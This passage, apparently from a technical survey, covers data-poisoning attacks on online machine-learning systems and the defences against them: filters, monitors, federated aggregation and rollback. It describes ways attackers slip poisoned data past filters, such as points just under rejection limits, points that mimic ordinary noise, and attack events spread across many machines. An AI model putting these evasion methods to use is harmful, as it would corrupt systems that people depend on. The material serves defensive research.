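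Their linear classifier uses regularisation instead, which shrinks the parameters a little at every update. If no input is longer than 1 and the regularisation strength is σ, the parameter vector cannot grow longer than 1/σ, whatever the attacker sends. Stronger regularisation lowers this limit but also restricts what the model can learn from clean data.

Bose and colleagues chose the regularisation strength and learning rate by minimising a weighted sum of the loss on clean data and the certified loss under attack. They tuned these settings on related tasks, such as telling 4s from 9s, before applying them to 1s and 7s, because an operator rarely knows the future stream. They certified the loss for hostile shares of 1% to 5%. The operator has to decide whether that loss is low enough, since these shares don't mark the point at which the learner fails. Each certificate also applies to one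 distribution of clean data, so the operator would need to calculate a new one after a real change in that distribution.

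## Rejecting suspicious examples before the model learns from them

A filter discards an extreme example instead of limiting its effect, as a cap does. Suppose the running-mean learner ignores any point more than 2 away from its current value w, instead of capping the difference at 2. Repeatedly sending 10s then has no effect, whereas it shifted w by 0.22 under the cap. But an attacker who knows the rule can keep sending points just under w + 2, which shifts w by the same 0.22. If the true mean moves from 0 to 10, the capped learner adapts slowly, while the filtered learner rejects every new point and never moves.

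Most filters for incremental learners check how far an example lies from known data, whether its label matches the current model's prediction, or whether training on it worsens results on trusted data.

### Distance from known data

Wang and colleagues analysed four defences for online logistic regression with two classes. The norm filter rejects any input longer than a set limit. The centroid filter also rejects an example that is too far from the average of the class on its label. The slab filter measures the distance from the same average, but only along the line that joins the two class averages. Its score for an input x with label y is

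|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the positive and negative classes. Both filters calculate these averages from an initial set of clean data that the attacker can't change. The fourth defence, a labelling oracle, is a person or program that labels whatever inputs the attacker sends.

The analysis concerns an attacker who knows the defence and wants to drive the model to a chosen target. In logistic regression, an input x labelled −1 causes the same update as the input −x labelled +1. Each accepted example therefore pushes the model in the direction yx, and a filter amounts to a set of permitted pushes. This gives three regimes:

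- In the easy regime, the attacker can use pushes of any length, down to almost zero, that point straight from the current model to the target. A few well-chosen examples then bring the model very close to it. The norm filter is always in this regime, however low its limit.
- In the hard regime, all the permitted pushes lie in a convex region that contains no point in the target's direction. No combination of them can produce the target, so the attacker fails however many examples they send.
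- In the intermediate regime, some permitted pushes point towards the target, but very short ones are not allowed. The attack may be fast, slow or impossible.

An example with one parameter shows how much the intermediate cases can vary. The parameter starts at 0.5, the attacker's target is 1 and the learning rate is 1. If the attacker can choose any input up to 10, a single input of about 1.63 reaches the target. If the only permitted input is 10, the attacker needs at least 8 copies of it, and if the only permitted input is 20, at least 551. The model already classifies these large inputs correctly and very confidently, so each copy barely changes the parameter. If the only permitted input is 2.5, the first copy moves the parameter past the target to about 1.06, and later copies move it further away. Wang and colleagues count reaching the target in this case as impossible, but a real attacker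 would probably be satisfied with 1.06.

They did not test the labelling oracle, because they had no suitable labelling functions for their datasets. The theory suggests that correct labels give only partial protection. Suppose a linear rule w determines the correct labels. No correctly labelled example can push the model away from w, so the attacker can't drive it to −w, the rule that gets every answer wrong. But inputs very close to the boundary between the classes push the model almost at right angles to w, and targets in those directions are in the easy regime. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model pointing that way does little better than guessing.

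### Dimension and class separation

The centroid and slab filters differ most when the data have many features. Suppose there are 100 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 around its class average. The two classes average +2 and −2 on the first feature and 0 on all the others.

The slab filter then uses only the first feature. If it accepts values within 1.5 of the class average, it keeps 87% of the clean examples, and every permitted push has a positive first component, so the attacker can't reverse the model. The limit can rise to 2, which keeps 95% of the clean examples, before the filter leaves the hard regime.

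A typical clean example is about 10 away from its class average because it varies in all 100 features, so the centroid filter needs a radius of about 10 to keep even half the clean examples. That radius is in the easy regime, which begins once the radius exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer class average, here only 2.

The farther apart the classes are, the more clean examples the slab filter can keep without leaving the hard regime. It could keep only 68% if the class averages were +1 and −1, but 99.7% if they were +3 and −3.

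Wang and colleagues first tested the semi-online adversary, who added all the hostile examples at the end of the stream. They used breast cancer records (9 features), film reviews (100 features), and images of digits and of clothing (784 features each). The attacks added between 80 and 200 examples, and most aimed to reverse the clean model. Even when the slab filter kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples, it remained in the hard regime, where the final model's error stayed low. An attack designed for offline learners was ineffective because it ignored the order of the data.

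The results did not always match the predicted boundaries. With very strict limits, some attacks failed in the regime predicted to be easy, because each example moved the model so little that the attacker ran out of examples. When the researchers raised the learning rate from 0.01 or 0.05 to 1, these attacks succeeded. A filter may therefore pass a test because the attacker had too few examples.

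The fully-online adversary has a harder task because clean examples keep arriving and repair the model. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases. In both, the norm filter is the only defense, and there is one hostile example for every ten clean ones. In the first, each input is +1 or −1 and its label is its sign. The model can learn the whole rule from any one clean example, so the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples.

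In the second case, each clean input contains information about only one of 10,000 features. A clean example therefore corrects one parameter and adds at most 0.52 to the sum of the parameters. A hostile example can lower 1,000 correct parameters at once and subtract at least 15.8 from the sum, about three times the most that ten clean examples can add. The attacker has a more than 99% chance of causing errors on at least half of the first million clean examples.

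In the experiments on real data, the attacker supplied 10% of a stream of 400 or 1,000 examples, at random positions. The slab filter did best on all four datasets, and it still kept errors low when the attacker's share rose to 20%. The centroid filter did better than the norm filter on every dataset except the film reviews. The breast cancer task was the easiest to protect. The film reviews were the hardest, and when the filter was weak, the attacker caused more errors there than it supplied examples.

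The number of features does not fully explain these differences, since the images have almost eight times as many as the reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images were easier to protect because they are more regular, all being centred and similar in size.

These tests did not include drift, which would be a problem for filters with fixed class averages. Suppose the positive class average in the 100-feature example moves from 2 to 5. A slab filter with a limit of 1.5 then rejects about 93% of new positive examples, although they are further from the negative class than before. The operator could keep recalculating the averages from accepted data, but an attacker could then move them gradually, as in the attack on the centroid anomaly detector.

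### Disagreement with the current model

Collinge and colleagues use the current model to filter new examples, rejecting any whose label the model gives a probability below 0.1. They tested this rule on their digit attack, which had doubled the confusion between 6s and 9s. With the rule, the attack had no effect, and performance without an attack did not fall.

The attacker in this test did not try to avoid the filter, and a simple calculation suggests how much that might matter. Suppose a logistic model has a learning rate of 0.1, inputs between −1 and 1, and one parameter, θ, which starts at 10. An attacker wants to reduce θ to 0, where the model can only guess, and no clean data arrive in the meantime. Without the filter, the attacker needs about 110 examples.

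With the filter, the attacker has to start with small inputs. At θ = 10, the model assigns the label +1 a probability of 0.12 for an input of −0.2, so the learner accepts the example. As θ falls, the attacker can use larger inputs at the same probability. The filter does not stop the attack but makes it almost three times as long, at about 300 examples. In a real stream, the extra time would give clean examples more opportunity to undo the damage.

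The rule also assumes that the model is usually right. After a real change in the data, the model may be confidently wrong, and the learner will then reject the examples that could correct it. For example, a spam filter might give mail from a new supplier only a 3% chance of being legitimate. When the user corrects the label, the learner rejects the correction, so the next message from the supplier gets 3% again. Collinge and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold would make it harder for the model to follow drift, but they did not test this.

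Müller and colleagues apply a similar check to a fixed dataset. They train a model on all the data, including any poison, and use it to calculate the probability of each example's label. They then sort the examples by this probability, find where it rises most steeply, and discard everything below that point. They retrain on the rest and repeat the process. The method needs no trusted data or estimate of the share of poisoned examples, but it works only if the model learns enough from the clean majority to recognise the wrong labels. They stop training early so that the model does not memorise those labels.

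They compared this method with three others on seven small datasets in which 10% of the examples were hostile. One of the others rejects an example if more than 60% of its ten nearest neighbours share a different label. The remaining two use distance or local density within each class, and both need trusted data. The paper reports errors as shares of the whole dataset, which work out as follows:

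| Filter | Clean examples rejected | Hostile examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1.8% | 22% |
| Nearest-neighbour labels | 3.4% | 18% |
| Distance within class | 5.2% | 36% |
| Local density within class | 4.1% | 31% |

Their filter rejected the fewest clean examples, but the nearest-neighbour filter caught slightly more poison. On average, their method raised the poisoned models' accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 96% for models trained on clean data. It did worst on the spam dataset, where it missed more than half of the hostile examples and raised accuracy only from 81% to 84%.

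In a stream, the operator has to either decide about each example before seeing the rest or collect a batch and filter it. A batch is less reliable than a full dataset because an attacker can concentrate hostile examples in it. If 60% of a batch is hostile, a model trained on that batch alone may treat the clean labels as the wrong ones. The operator could instead filter with a model trained on older data, but that model may reject examples that reflect real changes, as in the spam example.

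The method better suits a learner that periodically retrains from a buffer, although drift can still cause trouble. If the correct label for some kind of input has recently changed, the new examples will be a small minority in the buffer and will look mislabelled. Müller and colleagues also expect their method to work less well when some classes are much larger than others.

### The effect on trusted data

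The Reject on Negative Impact test directly measures how much a new message harms a spam filter. The operator trains the filter on a sample of mail with and without the message, then compares the two versions on other messages whose labels are known to be correct. If the new message clearly makes the results worse, the operator leaves it out of the training data. In Nelson and colleagues' SpamBayes trial, the test caught every dictionary-attack email.

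The dictionary emails are unusually easy to catch this way because each one changes the scores of thousands of words. A small training sample makes the attack easier to see. In the mailbox of 10,000 messages described earlier, one attack email raises the raw score of a typical rare word from 0.09 to 0.13. In a sample of only ten legitimate and ten spam messages, the same email raises the score from 0 to 0.48 for a word that appears in one legitimate message and no spam. But a small sample also exaggerates the effect of ordinary messages.

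The test is less suited to the focused attack, in which the attacker wants the filter to block one particular future message. This attack affects only the filtering of messages similar to the target, and the trusted set may not contain any.

Testing every example can also take a lot of computation. Müller and colleagues note that a dataset of 1,000 examples requires 1,000 rounds of training, compared with two for their method. They add that the test can overfit when the dataset is small relative to the number of features. An online learner can avoid retraining by taking a trial step, measuring the loss on the trusted data, and reversing the step if the loss rises too much. With 200 trusted examples, however, each update needs 200 extra predictions, and an attacker could exploit this extra work by sending more data.

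Rejecting every example that raises the trusted loss would also reject clean examples. Suppose the clean points for the running mean are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, and w is already at the correct value of 0. Every clean point then moves w slightly away from 0 and raises the loss. The test must therefore allow small increases in loss, and an attacker can send many examples that each stay just under the limit. The preparatory batches in accumulative poisoning are designed to have little effect on accuracy, so they could also pass.

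As with the pair of fast and slow models, the operator must keep the trusted examples up to date, or the test may reject correct new data.

### Attack strength and detectability

An attacker usually has to weaken the attack to avoid a filter. The examples that change an online logistic model most have large input norms and labels that contradict the model's predictions. These are also the examples that distance and label filters are most likely to reject.

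In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) tested this conflict on LASSO, a form of regression that also selects which features to use. They first used an existing attack to create hostile examples for datasets of spam, credit applications and congressional votes, and mixed two hostile examples with 40 ordinary ones. Three of their four anomaly detectors gave the hostile examples the highest anomaly scores on every dataset. They then changed the attack so that each hostile example had to stay close to a real one. In most cases, the new examples no longer had the highest scores.

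In a simpler test with 50 artificial clean points, one hostile point reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8% when there was no filter. With a filter that rejected points too far from their nearest neighbour, the hidden attack could reduce accuracy only to about 94%, even though the attacker knew how the filter worked. The filter removed about three-quarters of the damage, and three different distance limits gave almost the same result. Frederickson and colleagues warn that a more sensitive filter would also reject real drift.

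More recent work on regression is less encouraging. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, had the attacker maximise

α × (damage to the model) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and mostly about staying hidden at α = 0.1. The estimated risk is lowest when the hostile points lie about one standard deviation above or below the clean regression line, where they look like ordinary noise. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not which defence the operator uses.

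The researchers tested the attack on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. Without a defence, a lower α meant less damage, as expected from the trade-off between strength and detectability. But at α = 0.1, most of the defences made the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

Filtering can do harm when it removes clean examples instead of hostile ones. TRIM, one of these defences, repeatedly fits the model to the examples with the smallest errors, and the operator must set in advance how many examples to discard. Suppose 20% of the data are hostile but look like ordinary noise, and TRIM discards the 20% with the largest errors. If all the discarded examples are clean, the operator loses a quarter of the clean data, and the hostile share rises from 20% to 25%.

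TRIM can fail even against more obvious points when a large share of the data is hostile. In an artificial example, it removed the hostile points when they made up 20% of the data but began to fail at about 24%, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of hostile points. They suggest that the hostile points had pulled the regression line so close to themselves that the clean points had larger errors than the hostile ones.

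These results are compatible with those of Frederickson and colleagues, whose attacker had only one hostile point in 51. Staying hidden makes each point weaker, but an attacker with enough points can make up for that. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker could control a large share of the data if the data came from many identical sensors with the same vulnerability. An attacker would find it harder to control 20% or more of the data in a public service with many independent users. At α = 0.1, the attack is weak, so much of the extra error may come from the defences discarding useful data.

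Their own filter, BayesClean, rejects a point if its value is too many standard deviations from the model's prediction. It estimates the standard deviation from the data, including ordinary noise and uncertainty about the model. When hostile points disagree with clean ones, the estimate rises and the accepted range widens. This probably makes the filter reject fewer clean points, but it can also let in more poison. BayesClean doesn't need trusted data or knowledge of what share of the points is hostile, and it did better than most of the other defences when that share was above 20% to 30%. With fewer hostile points and a more aggressive attack, it was roughly as good as the others. The researchers split the data at random to exclude drift, so it is unclear how BayesClean would handle a stream.

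### Hostile examples that look too typical

Beta poisoning avoids outlier filters by creating inputs close to the average of a class. The attacker combines several real examples from that class into a new input, then gives it the label of another class. With enough of these examples, a linear classifier cannot separate the classes.

In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) look for examples that are too close to other data. One filter rejects examples unusually near their neighbours, and another rejects examples too near the average of a class other than their own. In tests on one pair of image classes from MNIST and one from CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 20%, both filters caught every hostile example and rejected no clean ones. A third filter compares the most common label among an example's nearest neighbours with the most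 common label in a larger neighbourhood. It caught at least 98% of the hostile examples but also rejected about a fifth of the clean examples on MNIST and about an eighth on CIFAR-10.

The perfect scores are a best case, because the researchers chose the distance limits that worked best against this attack on these datasets. They leave attackers who adapt to the filters for future work. An attacker might avoid the first filter by spreading the hostile examples further apart. That filter might also reject legitimate data that are repetitive, such as automated emails. To use the second filter, an operator has to know which class the attacker is imitating, though an operator with only two classes could check both.

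Some of the filters for online learners might also stop Beta poisoning. A Beta example's label contradicts its input, so a well-trained model should give that label a low probability, and the rule by Collinge and colleagues would then reject the example. In the earlier 100-feature example, a Beta example labelled positive would lie near −2 on the first feature, 4 away from the positive average. The slab filter with a limit of 1.5 would reject it, but the centroid filter with a radius of 10 would not. None of the studies described here appears to have tested these filters against Beta poisoning.

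### False rejections and trusted data

The filters differ widely in how much clean data they discard. When Wang and colleagues tested filters on continuous streams, error was usually lowest with limits that discarded 10% or 30% of the clean examples. The method by Müller and colleagues discarded 1.8%. The two studies used different attacks and datasets, so these figures are not enough to judge which filter is better.

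When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-rejection rate can reject more clean examples than hostile ones. Suppose 1% of 10,000 examples are hostile, and a filter performs as well as Müller and colleagues' method did on average. It would reject 78 hostile examples and about 180 clean ones. With no hostile examples, their method discarded 1.9% of the data on average, because it always searches for a place to cut. Average accuracy fell only from 96% to 95%.

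The loss may matter more in a changing stream than it appears to from these percentages. Filters tend to discard unusual examples, so a new kind of input that makes up 1% of the traffic could disappear from training while the overall rejection rate stayed low. An operator could measure this by recording rejection rates separately for new customers or new types of input. The operator could also have someone review the rejected examples, but an attacker could fill the review queue with junk.

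Trusted data can reduce some of these mistakes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested DUTI, a method that uses a small trusted set to find the training examples that most affect the model's errors. It did well on three of their four datasets but poorly on house prices. The centroid and slab filters need trusted data too. Wang and colleagues set aside 100 clean examples for the breast cancer task, 1,000 for each image task and 5,000 for the film reviews.

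If people have to check the labels, an operator who could label 100 examples a day would need 50 days to replace the 5,000 reviews after the data changes. A smaller set would be quicker to replace but would give less accurate class averages. Filters that use the current model or the incoming data avoid this work, but they become less reliable if the attacker has already changed the model or supplies a large share of the data.

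## Recognising an attack from the model's behaviour, and restoring the model

Filters judge one example at a time, so an attacker can get past them with many examples that each look harmless. The combined effect may still show in the model's accuracy, in how its predictions change between versions, or in how one contributor's updates change over time. By then the model has usually learned from some hostile data, so the operator has to repair it.

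### Accuracy monitoring

The simplest monitor tests each new version of the model on examples with known labels and raises an alarm if accuracy falls. The number of examples determines how small a fall it can detect. If normal accuracy is 90% and the operator tests each version on a fresh sample of 200, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard errors does not go off for a measured fall of less than 6.4 points. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.9 points. Reusing the same examples for every version removes some of this noise, but those examples go out of date as the data drift.

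An overall score can also stay the same while performance on one part of the task falls. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, simulated water plants that jointly train a detector of attacks on their equipment. They treat denial of service as easy to detect from the loss on validation data, so their attackers instead teach the detector to accept a few chosen attacks as normal. When the server simply averaged the plants' updates, the detector's recall on those attacks (the share of attack data it flagged) fell by 6.0 to 8.6 points. Its overall F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, did not fall. Normal operation made up 88% of the test data, and the chosen attacks were part of the rest.

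The operator can track accuracy separately for each class or type of customer, but this needs more labelled data and causes more false alarms. If the operator tested 100 groups daily with the same limit of three standard errors, chance alone would cause a false alarm about once a week.

Monitoring can also detect an attack too late. In accumulative poisoning, accuracy may stay nearly normal until the trigger batch arrives. If the correct labels for live traffic arrive a week later, accuracy measured on that traffic is a week out of date.

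### Comparing the current model with an earlier one

The method that Zhu and colleagues designed for accumulative poisoning compares two versions of the model on the same image. If the earlier version gives class k the probability pₖ and the current version gives it qₖ, the difference between them is

D = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

They call this the memorization discrepancy, D. Suppose the earlier model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the current model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.04. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.7, D is 0.53.

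The attacker designs each poisoned image to have a particular effect on the current model. An older version has different parameters, so the same alteration usually affects it differently, and the two versions disagree more about the image than they would about a clean one. The table gives average discrepancies on CIFAR-10 for two types of network, by the number of passes over the data between the two versions:

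| Passes between versions | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

The poisoned images stand out clearly with ResNet. With VGG-11, clean images had the higher average in the first three rows, so an operator who compared against too recent a version would suspect the wrong images. Zhu and colleagues say there is no general rule for choosing the interval.

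Their defence corrects suspicious images instead of rejecting them. If an image's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the learner adjusts its pixels in small steps to lower the current model's loss on the image's label, which tends to undo the attacker's changes. The adjustment stops when the discrepancy falls below the threshold or after a fixed number of steps, and the learner then trains on the result. Because the comparison model stays fixed while the current model keeps changing, the discrepancy grows over time even for clean images. The threshold therefore rises with each batch, starting at 0.5 and increasing by 0.02 each time for CIFAR-10.

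These are the final accuracies after the trigger batch, and after 100 batches of clean data with no attack:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, attack | CIFAR-10, clean | SVHN, attack | SVHN, clean | CIFAR-100, attack | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 84.4% | 70.4% | 93.4% | 32.6% | 55.8% |
| Gradient clipping | 75.1% | 86.2% | 88.3% | 94.5% | 43.8% | 60.2% |
| Correcting every image | 75.3% | 77.2% | 88.7% | 89.9% | 44.4% | 49.5% |
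| Correcting suspicious images | 77.3% | 84.7% | 88.8% | 94.7% | 45.4% | 55.0% |

Correcting only selected images clearly works better than correcting all of them. Selective correction has a much smaller advantage over clipping, at 0.5 to 2.2 points under attack, and clipping did better on clean data in two of the three datasets. Clipping is also much faster. On CIFAR-10, a batch took 0.021 seconds with no defence, 0.025 with clipping and 0.324 with selective correction. An attacker could exploit the slowness of selective correction by sending images that need the full number of correction steps.

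The threshold also catches many clean images. In a run without an attack, 28% of the CIFAR-10 images exceeded it. A high threshold let 87.5% of the poison through, with accuracy at 87.1%, and a low one let 12.5% through but reduced accuracy to 80.8%. The shares of poison that got through are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests a small sample. The right threshold also depends on the comparison model. When Zhu and colleagues used a version saved after 30 passes instead of 20 but kept the same threshold, final accuracy under attack fell to 63.6%. Re-estimating the threshold from clean data brought accuracy back up to 76.8%.

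An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to keep the discrepancy low, but this limits the damage. In a test on an undefended model, the strictest version of this constraint reduced the collapse from 30.0 points to 5.4. The test did not measure how much of the remaining attack the defence would catch.

### Why drift and attack look alike

Drift detectors react to change, which attacks and genuine shifts both produce. Korycki and Krawczyk describe two of the best-known detectors. The Drift Detection Method looks for a rise in the classifier's error rate, while ADWIN keeps a window of past data and compares the averages of its older and newer parts. Neither uses information about why the change occurred. Korycki and Krawczyk conclude that existing detectors cannot distinguish real drift from drift that an attacker has simulated.

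In some cases no detector could tell an attack from a legitimate change using the data alone. Suppose a spam filter starts receiving invoice messages that users have marked as legitimate. A new supplier and an attacker with several accounts could produce the same records. To tell them apart, the operator needs other information, such as who sent the messages, whether independent users agree about them, or a trusted person's judgement of a few of them.

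The way a change develops may also help distinguish an attack from a real change. In what Korycki and Krawczyk call gradual drift, the stream alternates between an old pattern and a new one, and the old pattern becomes rarer until it disappears. An attacker who controls 10% of the stream can produce a similar mixture but cannot make the clean pattern disappear. An operator who waits may therefore see a real change continue past 10%, while the attacker's share stays there. But some real changes affect only a small part of the data and would also stop at 10%, and waiting delays the learner's adaptation to every real change.

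Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct recent data. When the data change, the reconstructions get worse, and the detector reports drift. A robust form of gradient descent and a modified scoring function limit the effect of corrupted examples on the network. Korycki and Krawczyk report that the detector was highly robust on streams with either full or few labels. They also propose a measure, Relative Loss of Robustness, to track how a detector's performance changes as the attacker adds more hostile examples. Coherent false patterns remain harder to deal with, because real changes also produce coherent patterns.

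Zhu and colleagues made one comparison between poisoned data and a natural shift. They gave the CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen, and found that poisoned images were more sensitive than these photographs to the age of the comparison model. However, the house numbers were unrelated to the original images, not a new version of the same task. Ordinary drift might be harder to distinguish from poisoning, because once the current model starts to learn a real change, it will disagree with the earlier version about the new data.

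### Contributors who differ from one another

When many people or computers supply data, the operator can look for contributors who behave unusually. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes how SHERPA, a research project on the risks of machine-learning systems, tested this on a detector of unusual process launches. Each of 247 computers counted how often one program started another over 24 hours. A central server added up the counts, which came to 22,478,835 launches across 41,975 different pairs of programs.

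The detector gives a pair of programs a low score if both are common but the first rarely starts the second. A word processor that opens a command prompt is a typical example and often a sign of a phishing attack. The server sets alarm levels at fixed percentiles of all the scores, so the lowest 1% of events, for instance, get a more serious rating than the lowest 10%.

One compromised computer tried to make a suspicious launch look normal. This is evasion rather than denial of service, but an attacker who wanted to ruin the detector would use the same channel. In the first attack, the computer reported false launches of the chosen pair of programs. This worked about half the time with the number of launches the attacker calculated, and every time with 20% more. In the second, it reported negative counts for the two programs, which a simple validity check would reject. The third was the attack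 mentioned earlier, which shifts alarm levels by reporting rare, unrelated launches. It moved one pair from anomaly category 50 to category 30 with 9,047 false events, and another from 40 to 10 with 345,466.

Two common defences are to group the contributors' data and reject outliers, and to reject any contributor too far from the combined model. Neither suited this system, because honest computers differed too much. The average computer reported about 91,000 launches, but one reported 5.6 million, a quarter of the total. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the scores from four of the computers, and the distributions looked completely different.

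Kirichenko and colleagues then compared a computer with its own past behaviour. They took one machine's normal report, with 93,423 launches, and added the events that the attacks needed. Injections of 13,683 and 145,920 events for the first attack showed up clearly, as did those for the third, but injections of a few hundred events did not. They judged this by looking at plots for a single machine, so the experiment gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The method also needs a clean history, and a machine that was hostile from the start has none. An attacker with 50 machines could split 13,683 events into about 274 per machine, which would be hard to see.

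Changes in the combined model gave a similar result. In the smaller version of the third attack, the alarm levels moved so little that ordinary drift could explain the change. In the larger version, the density of low scores rose by a factor of 30, which an automatic check could have caught.

A denial-of-service attack by the same route would need far more data. If the scores stayed the same, an attacker would have to report about 22 million ordinary launches to double the number of honest events below a given alarm level. That is roughly as many as all the other computers reported together, and four times as many as the busiest machine reported. If each computer sent frequencies instead of counts, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, one machine would have 1/247 of the total influence.

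### Screening updates without seeing the data

In federated learning, the server receives model updates and not the data behind them. Nijsse and colleagues tested how well checks on the updates work when the attacker poisons the data and then trains normally. They divided records from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant built for security research, among ten simulated plants. Three of these were hostile and trained on recorded or fabricated attack data as if they showed normal operation. The table shows how seven ways of combining the updates, less one with more varied results, dealt with four such attacks:

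| Method | Hostile updates admitted | Recall lost on chosen attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 6.0–8.6 |
| Median of each parameter | 100% | 4.2–6.2 |
| Cap on update length | 100% | 2.7–6.5 |
| Average without extreme values | 34% | 1.4–5.3 |
| Krum | 0% | 9.2 |
| FLTrust | 8–11% | 1.4–2.0 |

Krum keeps only the single update closest to its neighbours. It admitted no hostile updates, but the detector learned from only one plant at a time, and recall fell more than it did with the plain average. FLTrust did best. It compares the direction of each update with that of an update the server calculates from its own clean data, so unlike the other methods, it needs trusted data. The seventh method, FoolsGold, looks for clients whose updates remain too similar to one another. It admitted every update from an attack that optimised small changes to the sensor readings.

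Nijsse and colleagues instead check the data against physical rules. A tank's level must change in line with the water flowing in and out, and a running pump must produce a flow. The system learns these rules from clean records and rejects a plant's batch if more than 1% of its rows break any rule. On SWaT, this rejected all the fabricated batches and none of the batches from the ten honest plants. A cryptographic proof lets each plant show that its batch complies without revealing the readings.

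The rules do not protect against a plant that trains on honest data and then alters the update. Four such attacks all passed, and reversing the update lowered the plain average's recall by 7.1 points. The proof also does not guarantee that the plant trained on the batch it submitted for checking. An attacker can also adjust false data until they obey the rules. This worked for 38 of 60 batches, but the adjustments weakened the attack. Together, the rules and the adjustments removed 78% of the damage across five methods of combining updates. That result depends on a set of nine rules, which the researchers introduced after an initial set of five missed a ten-hour attack. On another test system with fewer useful flow measurements, the rules covered only 3 of 14 recorded attacks.

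*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about degradation. It simulates search ranking in a network without a central server, where users train ranking models on their own clicks and send the models to one another. Of the 100 users, 20 tried to make everyone's results worse. Ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.42 without an attack. It fell to 0.09 after 30,000 searches when the hostile users trained on clicks on irrelevant results and nobody had a defence.

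Their defence, RankGuard, tests each incoming model on the user's own past clicks, corrected for people's tendency to click whatever is near the top. For each past search, it calculates how much better the incoming model explains the clicks than the user's current one. If the average improvement over n searches is m and its standard deviation is s, then

t = √n · m / s

and the user's new model is a weighted average in which the incoming model has the weight

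α = 1 / (1 + exp(−4t))

Suppose a hostile model is worse by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 100 past searches its weight is 0.02, but with 25 it is 0.12, so the defence is weaker for new users. The table gives ranking quality on one of four datasets, for simulated users who click on all relevant results:

| Defence | Clicks on irrelevant results | Small shifts within the normal range | Reversed updates |
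|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| Average without extreme values | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FLTrust, using the user's clicks | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

Users who never accepted anyone else's model scored 0.326, so removing extreme values was much worse than working alone in two of the three attacks. Testing models on past clicks kept most of the benefit of sharing. This pattern did not hold on another dataset with noisier clicks, where RankGuard scored 0.303 against the irrelevant clicks and removing extreme values scored 0.418.

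Gregoriadis and colleagues also designed an attack for a hostile user who knows the victim's entire click history. Under this attack, RankGuard's quality was 0.28 after 17,500 searches, worse than working alone. Testing each model on a random fifth of the history made the test unpredictable and raised the score above 0.4. But the attacker had the advantage until users had made about 80 to 150 searches of their own.

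With 1,000 past searches, each test takes 0.13 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for FLTrust. An attacker who sent eight models a second could still keep one processor core fully occupied. Testing only on recent searches would reduce the computation. Gregoriadis and colleagues suggest it would also help the user's model follow changing interests, though they did not test it on changing data.

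### Going back to a saved version

After an alarm, the operator can stop updates, restore a saved version of the model and retrain it on the data that arrived after that save, leaving out the hostile records. The saved version has to predate the attack, not just the alarm. If the system saves a version every day and an attack goes unnoticed for ten days, the latest clean version may be 11 days old, and an operator who keeps only the last seven versions has no clean one left.

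Keeping many versions takes storage, which the operator can reduce by spacing older versions further apart. Six versions, about 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 days old, cover a month. In the ten-day example, the operator would have to restore the 16-day-old version and replay five more days of data than with daily versions.

Meanwhile new data keep arriving. If the backlog is B days of data and the learner can train c times as fast as data arrive, it catches up after

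B / (c − 1) days

A learner with a backlog of 11 days needs 2.75 days to catch up if it processes data at five times the speed of the stream, but 110 days at 1.1 times. A learner with little spare capacity may therefore never recover in practice, even if the operator has a clean version of the model and knows which records to remove.

The operator also has to work out when the attack began, for example by testing the saved versions on trusted examples to find where accuracy starts to fall. If the damage only ever grows, a binary search finds this point among 32 versions in five tests. But the earliest damage may be too small to measure. In the running-mean example, the attack shifts w by only 0.10 in its first two steps, so the operator could mistake a version saved then for a clean one. Restoring it would do little harm, because the learner soon corrects such a small error.

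That reasoning fails for accumulative poisoning, in which a version with normal accuracy may still collapse on the next trigger batch. An operator who has kept the batch that caused the collapse might do better to update a copy of each saved version on it, then restore the latest version that stays accurate. None of the studies described here tested this. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy was 86.3% before the attack and 77.3% after it with their defence, so an operator who knew when the attack began could have recovered nine percentage points by restoring the earlier model.

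Rollback is more useful the more slowly a learner recovers by itself. Suppose a learner that averages everything it has received gets 1,000 clean points at 0, then another 1,000 points, of which 900 are clean and 100 are hostile points at 10. Its average is then 0.5, and it needs 8,000 more clean points to fall to 0.1. Restoring the version saved at 1,000 points and replaying the 900 clean ones returns the average to 0. The learner with a constant rate of 0.05 gets from 1.0 to below 0.1 in 45 clean points, so rollback would help it very little.

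### Removing the attacker's records

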